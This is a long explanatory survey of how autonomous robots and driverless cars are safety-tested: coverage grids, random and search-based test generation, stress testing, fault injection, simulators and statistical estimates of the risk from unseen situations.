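The researchers gave several explanations for their disappointing results. Hawkins and Alexander suspected that their faults were too easy. They had written 20 but used only seven, all easy to trigger. Random testing found all seven, so no other method could have found more. Proma and Alexander used milder faults to address this, but these may not have been the kind that coverage helps to find. Hawkins and Alexander expected coverage to help with faults that depend on several features of a situation or on a particular sequence of events, but a slightly stricter recognition setting affects the car at every junction and in all weather. The turning-lorry fault shows only when several conditions coincide, and neither team compared coverage with random testing on a fault like that.

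Immature software is a more convincing explanation. About a third of Hawkins and Alexander's runs included an accident even without a seeded fault, and the CARLA car had 30 failures in 100. In the 2019 experiment, a seeded fault counted as found if its code ran and an accident followed, whatever caused the accident. If every seeded fault ran on every map, accidents that the faults didn't cause would account for about 2.3 of the seven faults per map, roughly half of what either method appeared to find. Hawkins and Alexander concluded that coverage would be more valuable for mature, complex software. No experiment described here used such software, so this remains a prediction. Tahir and Alexander would have preferred to use a carmaker's driving software but had to assemble their own.

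The axes were also a problem in the 2019 experiment. Hawkins and Alexander chose three distances largely because they were easy to understand and program, and many very different maps could fill the same cell. This choice seems to have mattered. The 218 random maps filled only 36% of the 216 cells, compared with about 64% expected if every cell had been equally likely, so the random generator strongly favoured some cells. Coverage guidance corrected much of this imbalance but found no additional faults, apparently because the neglected cells did not contain the kinds of situation that mattered for these faults.

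Proma and Alexander recommend adding axes, such as pedestrians, cyclists and other types of road. This could expose more faults, but a tenth axis with six levels would increase the CARLA grid from about 20 million cells to about 121 million. SitCov could include the new axis without extra runs if it continued to balance each axis separately, but it would still not be designed to cover the combinations.

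Covering situations evenly also has a limited advantage over a random generator that already picks each situation with equal probability. Suppose one of the 60 junction boxes contains a fault that shows every time the box is tested. A tester who tries each box once, in random order, will find it after about 30 runs on average, compared with 60 for a tester who picks a box at random each time. Halving the work is useful, but in a small experiment background crashes could easily hide a gain of this size.

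Coverage guidance should help much more when the generator rarely produces some situations. If the lorry at the crossroads appears on only one map in 1,000, a random tester will simulate about 1,000 maps before trying it. A coverage-guided tester must still generate about as many maps, but it can discard the repeats without simulating them. Hawkins and Alexander's program worked this way. It considered 20,000 maps and simulated about 170.

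Alexander and colleagues argue that estimates of how rare a situation is will be at least slightly wrong. This weakens the case for giving rare situations less weight, even when the generator imitates how often they occur on real roads. If a safety target allows testers to ignore anything with a probability below one in a million, they might want an estimate below one in 100 million before leaving a situation out.

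### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would need software that seldom crashes without a seeded fault. Testers would run each situation twice, once with the fault and once without, keeping everything else the same. They would credit the method with finding the fault only if the faulty version failed and the other passed. Tahir and Alexander reused their situations this way, but they subtracted total failures instead of comparing the runs pair by pair. Simulator results can also vary from run to run, so testers should repeat each pair.

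The faults should include some that appear only in particular combinations or sequences. Someone who has not seen the grid should choose them, because a team that knows the grid's axes might seed faults that its cells are bound to reveal. Real faults from the software's development would be better still. Researchers should then count how many different faults each method finds, since 50 crashes caused by one fault give developers only one thing to repair.

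The trial also has to be large enough to distinguish the methods. Telling a true failure rate of 40% from one of 37% with reasonable reliability would take about 4,100 independent runs for each method. Tahir and Alexander's computer took about two and a half hours for 100 runs, so each method would need roughly 100 hours. That is a small effort compared with developing a driverless car, but it is 41 times as many runs as in their experiments.

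Random testing is also a weak baseline. A company deciding whether to adopt situation coverage would probably already have tests based on its requirements, its code and known hazards. Alexander and colleagues said researchers should eventually examine whether situation coverage adds anything to such testing. The York experiments compare complete methods of generating tests, so they do not measure this.

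### Whether testers can avoid the claim

The main argument for situation coverage does not depend on these experiments. According to Alexander and colleagues, anyone who calls a robot's tests adequate is already claiming that they include an adequate range of situations. A team that reports a million simulated miles makes this claim without saying what happened in them. Since testers cannot avoid making the claim, they should state it and measure it.

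*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that manufacturers often cite the number of simulated miles, and calls for evidence that the simulation included different roads, traffic and weather. It also says that simple and relevant coverage criteria, like those used for software and hardware, cannot be defined for autonomous vehicles.

The York argument is a good reason to publish a list of tested situations, because outsiders can then see what is missing. In SCALOFT, for example, the researchers' model of the mine includes dust, methane, airflow, moisture and temperature, but the 32-cell grid includes none of them. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that the possible situations are limitless and that they had to choose where to begin. A safety engineer reading the grid can ask for tests in dust, which would be harder if the report gave only the number of flights.

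But the argument does not show that any particular grid is good. A team could fill every cell of a badly chosen grid and report 100% coverage. Alexander and colleagues say that a coverage measure needs a theory of why its cells divide the world usefully. The theory might rest on what has caused trouble for similar robots, on a general model of how robots work, or on a systematic breakdown of the environment. Tahir and Alexander chose junctions because so many road accidents happen there, which gave them some support of the first kind. They had less reason to think that six equal levels of cloudiness would separate safe situations from dangerous ones.

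### Axes from the same imagination

People choose the axes, so a grid can have the same gaps as a list of requirements. Proma and Alexander illustrate what system coverage might miss with the example of a courier robot in a corridor that meets two people carrying a large sheet of glass. The robot detects the people but not the glass, and tries to drive between them. Situation coverage would also miss this case unless somebody had put transparent objects on an axis.

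Alexander and colleagues reply that defining a grid is an indirect way of writing tests, so the people who do it are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes. This is plausible when the danger comes from a combination of conditions. An engineer might list grass as a surface and snow as weather without thinking about snow on grass, but the grid still contains that cell, and a program will try to fill it. A grid with water depth on one axis and speed limit on another would include the deep water on a 40 mph road that caught out a Waymo car in April 2026, even if nobody had foreseen that combination.

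The reply is weaker for things that no axis covers. A grid of vehicle types would not include an ice-cream van with an apparent missile on its roof unless someone thought of misleading objects. A grid for one robot would also leave out the queue of requests that built up in San Francisco, because that depended on how many cars needed help at once. Listing the parts of a situation may prompt engineers to think of more cases, as Alexander and colleagues hope, but the experiments did not measure this.

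York researchers have since tried using language models to suggest situations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system in which one model receives the robot's requirements and descriptions of the robot and its environment, then proposes arrangements of obstacles. A second model criticises the proposals. After a simulator runs the revised arrangements, the first model either varies those that caused trouble or tries something new. The researchers report that this found more edge cases and hazards than their baseline methods.

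Such a model has been trained on far more text than any engineer has read, so it may suggest a sledge or a sheet of glass that the courier's team forgot. It can also look for arrangements in which an obstacle is dangerous only because of where the other obstacles are. But people still write the descriptions it starts from, and the simulator must be able to represent whatever it suggests. If the simulator treats glass as a solid, visible wall, the courier will stop in front of it and pass the test.

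## Test methods that search for failures

Testers can look for failures directly instead of filling a grid of situations. They define what counts as harm, such as a collision, and a program generates tests until the robot causes it. Engineers can then replay and study the recorded failures. The methods differ mainly in how the program chooses the next test, and the simplest way is to choose at random.

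### Randomly generated worlds

In *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, Arnold and Alexander (2013) generate test maps with a technique that video-game developers use to build landscapes without drawing them by hand. Their program starts with a pattern of random noise, makes it coarser and turns part of it into obstacles. Different settings produce maps that resemble caves, rocky deserts or blocks of houses. The program then places robots on the map and gives each one a random route. It removes many of the points along the tested robot's route, so the robot has to find its own way around some obstacles.

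A second program monitors each run and adds penalty points for unwanted events. For example, the robot gets 10 points for coming too close to another robot and one more for every second it stays that close. Engineers then study the runs with the highest scores.

Arnold and Alexander generated 500 situations to test smoothed nearness diagrams, a collision-avoidance method that robotics researchers often use. Each situation contained the tested robot and up to five "dumb" robots, which followed their routes without avoiding anything. The average score was 61, but the top three runs scored 3,064, 1,574 and 988. In all three, the tested robot collided with a dumb one.

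In the top run, the robot turned a corner and hit another robot outside its field of view. It still could not see the other robot after the collision, so it kept pushing. In the second, two robots started very close together, and the tested robot kept switching between passing on the left and on the right. In the third, the robot saw another one approaching and could have escaped by driving at full speed, but the avoidance method makes it slow down near obstacles.

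The third run is the most informative because it exposes a weakness in the avoidance method itself. Yet it scored only a third as many points as the first, in which the robot was repeatedly penalized for hitting the same obstacle. An engineer who had time to study only one run and chose it by score would have picked the first.

To check the scoring, Arnold and Alexander also examined ten more of the 50 highest-scoring runs and found an accident or other abnormal behaviour in each. They then checked one in ten of the 227 runs that had scored below ten and found no scoring mistakes. That is only about 23 runs, so as many as one in eight of the low scores could still be wrong.

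Random worlds can contain combinations that nobody planned, and the moving robots allow some emergent interactions. But the generator cannot produce a factor that its programmers left out. These maps were flat and two-dimensional, so more runs would not have added a steep hill or a patch of snow.

Random tests can also cluster by chance. *Adaptive random testing* reduces this by choosing new tests far from earlier ones, on the assumption that failures are close together, as are passes. If the courier has stopped safely for pedestrians 10 and 12 metres away, the next test might use 40 metres instead of 11. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), on software trained by trial and error, questions whether testing only the hardest tasks is enough. It recommends evenly spread tests as a fallback when nobody knows where the failures are.

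### Steering tests towards a collision

*Search-based testing* uses the result of each run to choose the next. Testers supply a range for each quantity that may vary and a *fitness function*, a formula that scores how close a run came to failure. For the courier, the score could be its smallest distance from a pedestrian during the run.

Suppose the courier fails to recognise people carrying large umbrellas and never brakes for them. In the simulator it drives at 8 metres per second (29 km/h). A pedestrian with an umbrella starts 4 metres to one side of its path and walks straight across. The search can change *D*, her distance ahead of the courier when she sets off, and *w*, her walking speed. If we treat both as points, the smallest distance between them in metres is

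|*Dw* − 32| ÷ √(64 + *w*²).

A distance below 1 metre counts as a collision. The search program receives only the result of each run, not this formula. It changes one quantity at a time and keeps the change if the distance falls.

| Run | *D* | *w* | Smallest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 1.5 m/s | 3.4 m | Starting point |
| 2 | 40 m | 2.0 m/s | 5.8 m | Worse, so go back to run 1 |
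| 3 | 30 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | Better, so keep |
| 4 | 30 m | 1.8 m/s | 2.7 m | Worse, so go back to run 3 |
| 5 | 20 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 m | Collision |

Many tools use a *genetic algorithm* instead, which keeps a group of tests, discards the least dangerous and makes new ones by altering or combining the rest.

The search succeeds here because the distance shrinks gradually as the tests get closer to a collision. If the first pedestrian had no umbrella, the courier might stop two metres short of her every time, whatever her speed. All the runs would then score the same, so the scores would not guide the program towards adding an umbrella. The program might still add one by chance, but only if the testers had included umbrellas among the things it could change.

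*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares several ways of choosing tests for a robot that must keep its tool passing through a fixed point. Random testing recorded slightly more failures than a regular grid of about the same number of tests. A genetic algorithm concentrated its tests near the motor limits that trigger a known defect. Those tests revealed a difference between two versions of the control software that the overall random results had obscured. Because the researchers already knew about the defect, the experiment shows that a search can focus on a small problem area, but not that it would have found an unsuspected one.

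Simulations are slow, so some tools try to find more failures per run. Foresee, the tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), looks for near misses in driving runs that ended safely and then makes small changes at those moments. These changes turned many of the near misses into failures. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a search that uses a surrogate model to predict test results and corrects the model as real results arrive. The correction may take longer in very complex systems if the model's initial predictions are poor.

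A search can also find the same fault over and over, because small variations on one collision all score well. Arnold and Alexander criticised the developers of an earlier evolutionary method for not checking whether rising scores came from different faults or from worse consequences of the same one. An annual drone-testing competition addresses this problem by scoring variety separately. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), entrants place blocks on a drone's route and earn points for bringing the drone close to a block and for making their tests different from each other.

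### A search for hazards around a factory robot

In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) tested, in simulation, a robot arm that carries small metal parts between a workbench and a welder. In the real factory, walls and sensors keep the operator out while the arm moves. The simulation left out the walls and relied on a sensor that stops the arm when somebody enters its working area (the cell).

The two researchers used a hazard analysis to identify the events to watch for. Three were hazards: the arm exceeding a speed limit, moving too fast near something, and being involved in a collision. The other two were unsafe control actions, which may lead to harm without being harmful themselves. In one, the arm moves while something obstructs the cell, and in the other, it stops before reaching its target.

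The program gives each event a value from 0 to 1 for how close it came to happening. To score "too fast near something", it rates "too fast" and "near something" at each moment, takes the lower rating, and keeps the highest result from the whole run. If the arm is clearly too fast (1) but only fairly near the operator (0.4), the value at that moment is 0.4. The fitness of a run is then

10 × (sum of the three hazard values) + (sum of the two unsafe action values),

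which gives a maximum of 32.

Lesage and Alexander compared six ways of choosing tests, with 1,000 runs each. One was random, and the other five used earlier results to guide the search. All six triggered all five events and covered between 54.1% and 55.0% of paired conditions, such as a moving arm and an operator at the bench. The guided searches therefore had no real advantage over random testing. As in the situation coverage trials, failures were too easy to find. Only one method produced any run in which none of the events occurred.

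The runs exposed gaps in the hazard analysis. The researchers had expected an unsafe control action to accompany every hazard, but several hazards occurred without one. In some runs, the operator collided with a stationary arm, which the analysis had missed because it did not treat the operator's movements as control actions. In others, the arm reached outside the cell and hit the operator there. The program could find these cases because it checked for collisions as well as their expected causes. It could not find dangers that arise when a person and an arm react to each other, because the simulated operator stood still throughout each run.

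Proma and Alexander argue that SASSI's results would be hard to use as evidence of thorough testing in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe), because failures guide its search. They expect the same problem with any method guided by "failure badness".

If a guided search finds no collision in 1,000 runs, the scores alone do not show whether the arm is safe or the program spent 900 of those runs around one near miss at the corner of the bench.

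A team can record coverage while the search runs, as Lesage and Alexander did. However, some pairs of conditions in their tests were impossible, such as an operator standing at the bench and the welder at once, so nobody knows how close their 55% coverage was to the highest achievable figure. A team can also seed faults and check whether the search finds them. The objection matters most when a search finds nothing, because a collision that engineers can reproduce needs attention however they found it.

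### The most likely path to a failure

Almost any vehicle will crash if the others around it behave badly enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. The paper's method therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

Testers supply a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each *disturbance*, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's move. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the program can look for the failure with the highest value of

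log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ),

where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, given what is happening in the simulation at that moment.

Suppose the courier hits a pedestrian in two different runs. In one, the pedestrian stops halfway across (probability 0.1) and the camera misses her twice in a row (0.05 each time), for a combined probability of 0.00025. In the other, the pedestrian suddenly sprints (0.01) and the brakes respond late (0.001), for a combined probability of 0.00001. The method would favour the first sequence because it is 25 times as likely.

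The program chooses disturbances using *reinforcement learning*, learning by trial and error which choices lead to high scores. Lee and colleagues' version builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its runs on promising branches, while still trying ones it has rarely tried. If part of the simulator's state is hidden, the program chooses only the seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates its random events. The same seeds reproduce the same events, so the program can return to a promising moment and continue from there.

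Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally (30 and 152 metres). The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system it was meant to replace did not. This comparison shows developers what the new system does worse. It also excludes encounters in which a near collision was unavoidable, since the older system avoided it.

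Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied a version of adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. A learning program steered two other ships, each of which could change its route up to five times. If no collision occurred, the program received a penalty that grew with the distance by which the ships missed. It also lost points for abrupt turns and gained them for steering towards the tested ship.

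The researchers trained the program on 100 starting arrangements of ships. Training took more than five days on average, even with 64 processor cores. In five repetitions with their preferred learning algorithm, the programs caused a collision in 64 to 69 of the 100 arrangements. Programs trained with two other algorithms caused collisions in an average of 65.2 and 51.8 arrangements.

These figures are not accident rates, because the other ships were steering to cause collisions, and the researchers counted collisions in the same arrangements they had used for training. At least two of the arrangements without a collision are not evidence in the system's favour, because the other ships were too slow or too badly placed to reach the tested ship.

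The researchers then altered the avoidance system so that it turned left instead of right. The trained program caused collisions in only 19 arrangements, compared with 68 before. After further training against both versions, it caused 55 collisions. Most of the apparent improvement had come from the program's lack of training against the new version. A team that tests new software with a program trained only against an older version might therefore overestimate the improvement in safety.

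Because the attacking ships choose their routes during the run, this kind of search can find emergent interactions. But it can only combine disturbances that somebody has modelled, and its ranking of failures by likelihood is only as accurate as the probabilities that testers supply. If the courier's team assigns snow a probability of one in a billion, the search will rank a crash on snow near the bottom.

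### Simulated people with their own goals

Most people near a robot are pursuing their own goals, such as assembling a table, rather than trying to crash into it. In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) generated tests with software agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. In one case, a robot hands table legs to a factory worker. She asks for a leg, waits until the robot holds it out and says that she is ready. The robot should let go only if she is holding the leg, has her hand near it and is looking at it. A controlling program gives the worker different beliefs, which determine how she acts. For example, she may get bored and walk away.

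The researchers compared this method with *model checking* and a random method, using 160 tests for each. Model checking systematically explores a simplified model of the robot and the person. The random method strings human actions together without regard to the normal procedure. The table shows how many tests violated each requirement.

| Requirement | Random | Model checking | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
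| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the gripper when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

Random tests rarely followed the procedure far enough to check the first three requirements. In 157 of the 160 random tests, for instance, the robot never reached the point where the second requirement applied. But random tests found most of the violations of the gripper rule, the only one of the four requirements that the researchers classed as safety-related. The researchers judged the agents most effective because only the agents exposed a violation of the third requirement. However, the agents found two such violations in 160 tests and the other methods found none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

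Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, found a similar split between test methods in a related handover task. They used coverage-driven verification, in which coverage results guide the choice of further tests. The robot never hit the person in 100 fully random tests or in another 100 that ensured the robot was activated. It hit the person in one of only four tests derived from a model, moving faster than the permitted 250 millimetres per second. Yet the only two violations of the gripper rule came from the fully random tests. The researchers concluded that such tests can produce scenarios that an engineer has not foreseen.

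In both studies, the programs worked out the person's actions before the simulation started. A simulated worker could wait for a signal but couldn't make a new plan when the robot did something unexpected. The tests could therefore reach unusual sequences of human behaviour, but only some of the interactions that arise from them. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder planned to let their agents respond during the simulation.

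### Comparing runs when nobody knows the right answer

All these methods need a rule that identifies a failure. *Metamorphic testing* uses a weaker kind of rule that compares two related runs. Testers supply an ordinary test, a change to it, and a relation that should hold between the two results. They don't need to know the correct result of either run.

Suppose nobody has specified how far from a pedestrian the courier should stop. A tester runs the same test twice, changing only the colour of her coat. The courier stops 3 metres from her when the coat is blue and 0.8 metres when it is red. Coat colour should make no difference, so the courier has a fault, even if nobody can say which distance is right.

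Relations can also specify the direction in which behaviour should change. When the road offers less grip, the courier should drive more slowly or start braking earlier. If its software treats obstacles as close at ten metres on every surface, it will start braking at the same point however slippery the simulated ground is, which breaks the relation. The tester thus finds the fault behind the snow accident by considering grip, without having to anticipate snow.

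However, a robot that makes the same mistake in both tests will pass. If the courier mistakes a snowy verge for pale concrete, it may do so again when the tester mirrors the image, and the two answers will agree. The relation itself can also be wrong. For example, a tester might assume that adding a parked van beside the road should not change the courier's speed, when a careful courier would slow down because the van can hide a child. Results also vary normally between runs. If the courier's stopping point usually varies by half a metre, a difference of 30 centimetres between two runs is not evidence of a fault, so testers have to allow a tolerance or repeat each run several times.

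### Faults introduced on purpose

*Fault injection* tests whether a robot can cope with deliberate faults. Testers choose a fault, such as a frozen camera image or a false speed reading, decide when to introduce it, and record whether the robot stays safe. Earlier experiments used seeded faults for a different purpose, to measure how well a test method worked.

The danger of a fault depends heavily on when it occurs. A half-second failure of the courier's camera is harmless on an empty road but could be fatal as a child steps out. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) compares faults injected at random times with faults triggered by dangerous conditions from a hazard analysis. A fault counted as activated once its trigger occurred and false data entered the system. The experiment measured "hazard coverage", the probability that an activated fault leads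 to a dangerous state. If 50 faults are activated and 10 lead to danger, hazard coverage is 20%. Despite its name, it does not measure how many of the possible faults were tested.

Disabling a safety device is another way to inject a fault. In one of the SASSI searches, Lesage and Alexander removed the sensor stop that halts the arm when somebody enters the cell. They searched for the least dangerous example of each kind of hazard, as they did in a matching search with the stop working. The lowest score was 14.64 out of 32 without the stop and 1 with it. They took this as evidence that the stop reduced collisions.

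Fault injection can also include the people and networks a robot depends on. In a simulator, testers could give a robotaxi the wrong answer about a school bus that the remote agent gave in Austin. They could also cut the connection to 300 simulated couriers at once and watch the queue of requests grow.

### Language models and generative simulators

Writing the tests, configuring the simulator and reading the logs takes a lot of human work. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes giving much of this work to large language models. A developer describes a test in ordinary language, and a model turns it into a structured scenario and then into commands for a particular simulator. After the run, a model compares the log with the scenario, suggests why the robot failed and drafts follow-up tests.

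Their example is a drone that searches for a missing person in a forested canyon. It loses the person near dense foliage when gusts coincide with a poor satellite signal. The system might then suggest follow-up tests with stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of signal. These tests could show which condition mattered most, but they vary conditions that the developer had already named.

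*AutonomyLens* is an early design, and its developers report no experiment with it. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may invent an explanation, misread a scenario or sound too confident about a failure with several causes. They want developers to treat the model's output as a proposal and each explanation to cite specific events in the log. Hodge and colleagues at York have already tried their language-model system in a simulator.

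A *generative simulator* replaces part of a simulator with a neural network. Developers train the network on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each action, whether the robot is a car on a street or an arm picking up objects. A tester can request a crowd of children on a snowy verge without building the scene by hand.

Such a network can in one sense only recombine patterns from its recordings, but the resulting scenes may still be new to the robot's team. For example, it could put snow, a grass verge and a sledge in one scene when the recordings contain each of them but never all three together. The recordings may also include things that the team forgot to list. It is much harder to produce an event that is missing from the recordings and that no tester has imagined.

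Even when the network generates a new scene, it may simulate the robot's movement incorrectly. It might draw convincing snow but show the courier braking as if on dry tarmac, because few of its recordings show a heavy vehicle sliding. Developers could check this by withholding every recording of one kind of event, such as flooded streets, from training. They would then use the simulator to generate floods and compare both the images and the vehicle's movements with the withheld recordings. Without such a check, the generated scene can suggest a useful test but is weak evidence of how the real robot would behave.

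### The gap between simulation and reality

Most of these searches take place in simulators, because using real robots to search for collisions would be slow, expensive and dangerous. The results therefore depend on what the simulator contains and how accurate it is. SASSI's simulator, for example, recorded any contact between the operator and the arm as a collision, regardless of their speed or weight, so its results did not distinguish harmless contact from serious injury.

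An inaccurate simulator can hide real failures or produce false ones. The courier that left the road 16 metres from a crowd could not stop in time on real snow. In a simulator that gives snow the grip of grass, the courier stops in about 10 metres and passes. It can also fail a test that it would pass in reality if the simulator makes ordinary grass as slippery as snow.

Engineers can identify a failure that occurs only in simulation by repeating the test on a track. Arnold and Alexander chose their software platform partly because it lets developers run the same control software on a physical robot. Failures that the simulation misses are more dangerous, because nobody has an obvious reason to repeat a test that the robot passed. To find them, a team also has to repeat a sample of passed tests. It should compare measurements such as braking distance, because a pass or fail result can hide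 the difference between simulation and reality. With the crowd 30 metres away, the courier would stop in time on both real and simulated snow, but its braking distance would be almost twice as long on one as on the other.

A guided search can make simulator errors more troublesome. If a programming mistake lets pedestrians walk through parked vans, the search may soon produce mostly tests in which someone emerges from the side of a van directly in front of the courier. These tests score well because the courier cannot handle them, and they use up runs that could have found a real fault.

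The failures a search finds also depend on its test oracle. A program that minimises the distance to a pedestrian would not be guided towards the ice-cream van accident, in which nobody was hit, or towards 300 couriers blocking the streets while they wait for help. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), which extends a search method for drones to four-legged robots, says that the difficulty of designing realistic environments and oracles has limited the use of simulation-based testing.

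Even with a good simulator and a good oracle, engineers must decide whether a failure is realistic. Adaptive stress testing uses probabilities for this, while Sitorus and colleagues discouraged sharp turns. But a ship can move smoothly and still behave in an unlikely way, for example by gently adjusting its course five times to hit another ship.

Some collisions are also impossible to avoid by the time the danger appears. On dry tarmac, the courier needs about 5 metres to brake from 30 km/h, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who steps out 3 metres ahead. Discarding every such test would be a mistake, because if the street was lined with parked vans and close to a school, the courier should perhaps have slowed down ten seconds earlier. Engineers can start the simulation earlier to check whether driving more cautiously would have prevented the collision.

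## Estimating the risk from circumstances not yet seen

A search can find a failure without showing how often it would happen on real streets. Even if the courier's team repaired every failure that its searches found, it still wouldn't know how much danger remains. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the probability of a crash remains unknown even after tests reach 100% coverage.

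Floods, traffic breaks and misleading ice-cream vans occur on real streets at their natural rate, whether or not anyone has listed them. A long enough record of ordinary driving can therefore support an estimate of risk that includes unforeseen circumstances.

### The rule of three

Suppose the courier fleet has driven *n* miles without hitting anyone. Each mile carries the same small probability *p* of a collision, independently of the others. The probability of completing all *n* miles without a collision is

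(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This probability equals 5% when *pn* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 30,000 miles without a collision, the bound is one collision per 10,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but 30,000 miles is too short a record to show it.

The 95% means that a fleet with a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

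In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars must drive to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need more than 12 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, a RAND result that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use for comparison in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

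Fleets have grown since then. If each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November 2026 recalls drove 150 miles a day, they would together drive 275 million miles in about 13 months. But the cars would be in regular service, so passengers and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. Companies can report much sooner on more common events, as Waymo does with serious crashes, but a low rate of serious crashes does not establish a low rate of deaths.

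### Targets too strict to test

Engineers who build flight-critical software for airliners commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to show this by testing alone. A thousand copies running side by side would still take more than three centuries.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 and examined possible ways around it. Models that extrapolate from the faults already found still required excessive testing. Running several versions of a program would help if the versions failed independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

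Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Suppose engineers start with no idea of the failure rate *λ* and treat all values as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability density for *λ* is *t*e^(−*λt*). The probability that the system runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

∫₀^∞ *t*e^(−*λt*) × e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t* ÷ 2*t* = ½.

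A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify claiming only a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. To claim a much higher chance, engineers need evidence besides the test.

Many robots have less demanding reliability targets. In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues consider farm and factory robots that work in restricted areas, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. About 3,000 miles without a failure would be enough to show that a robot meets this target.

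### The chance of meeting something new

A collision-free record does not show how many kinds of circumstance the fleet has yet to meet. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the usual method for estimating this while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts.

Suppose the courier fleet records 10,000 encounters and sorts them by kind. Most kinds appear many times, but 40 appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is

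(kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (all encounters) = 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%.

This works because the next encounter relates to the 10,000 records collected so far in nearly the same way as a randomly chosen record relates to the other 9,999. The chosen record has no match among the others only if it is one of the 40 single sightings, which has a probability of 0.4%. A fleet with 1,000 encounters a day should therefore expect about four encounters tomorrow of kinds not yet recorded.

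The estimate can vary widely in small samples. If two circumstances are each seen only once in 100 encounters, the estimate is 2%, and a third such circumstance would raise it to 3%. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) addresses this weakness in work on sorting data into clusters.

Software testers use the same calculation. *STADS* (2018) applies it to *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, and counts inputs that follow the same path through the code as one kind. In one campaign, the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after 24. *STADS* uses this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new security flaw. This bound would fail for the courier if a familiar kind of encounter could still reveal a fault, for example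 if the robot had crossed grass a hundred times and then skidded on its first steep lawn.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues ask how much driving data a team must collect before it can trust its list of scenario types, such as lane changes and emergency braking. They add an imaginary, unseen type to the list and give it a probability. A program then draws scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem.

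When the imaginary type made up 0.1% of scenarios, three of the four lists tested required about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing every type, as the rule of three would suggest. The fourth required about 46,000 because it contained known types that were even rarer. Three of the lists were fictional, and the other had only six types, which earlier researchers had defined by hand. The experiment therefore shows how to do the calculation but doesn't establish whether any real list is complete.

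### What counts as a kind

All these estimates depend on how a team sorts the encounters into categories. If the courier's team uses only "vehicle", "person", "animal" and "object", probably no category will appear just once in 10,000 records, and the estimate will be zero. If it records everyone's exact position, clothing and speed, every encounter will be unique and the estimate will be 100%.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect with data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting the data by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. The paper presents this as a Good–Turing result, but the researchers calculated it from the observed frequencies, which give unseen kinds a probability of zero.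 The 95% therefore describes how thinly the divisions spread the existing data and does not estimate how much is missing.

Ideally, the uniformity hypothesis would hold for each kind, but the team cannot confirm this from the count. If the log lists all closed lanes as one kind, a lane closed in an unfamiliar way will not count as new.

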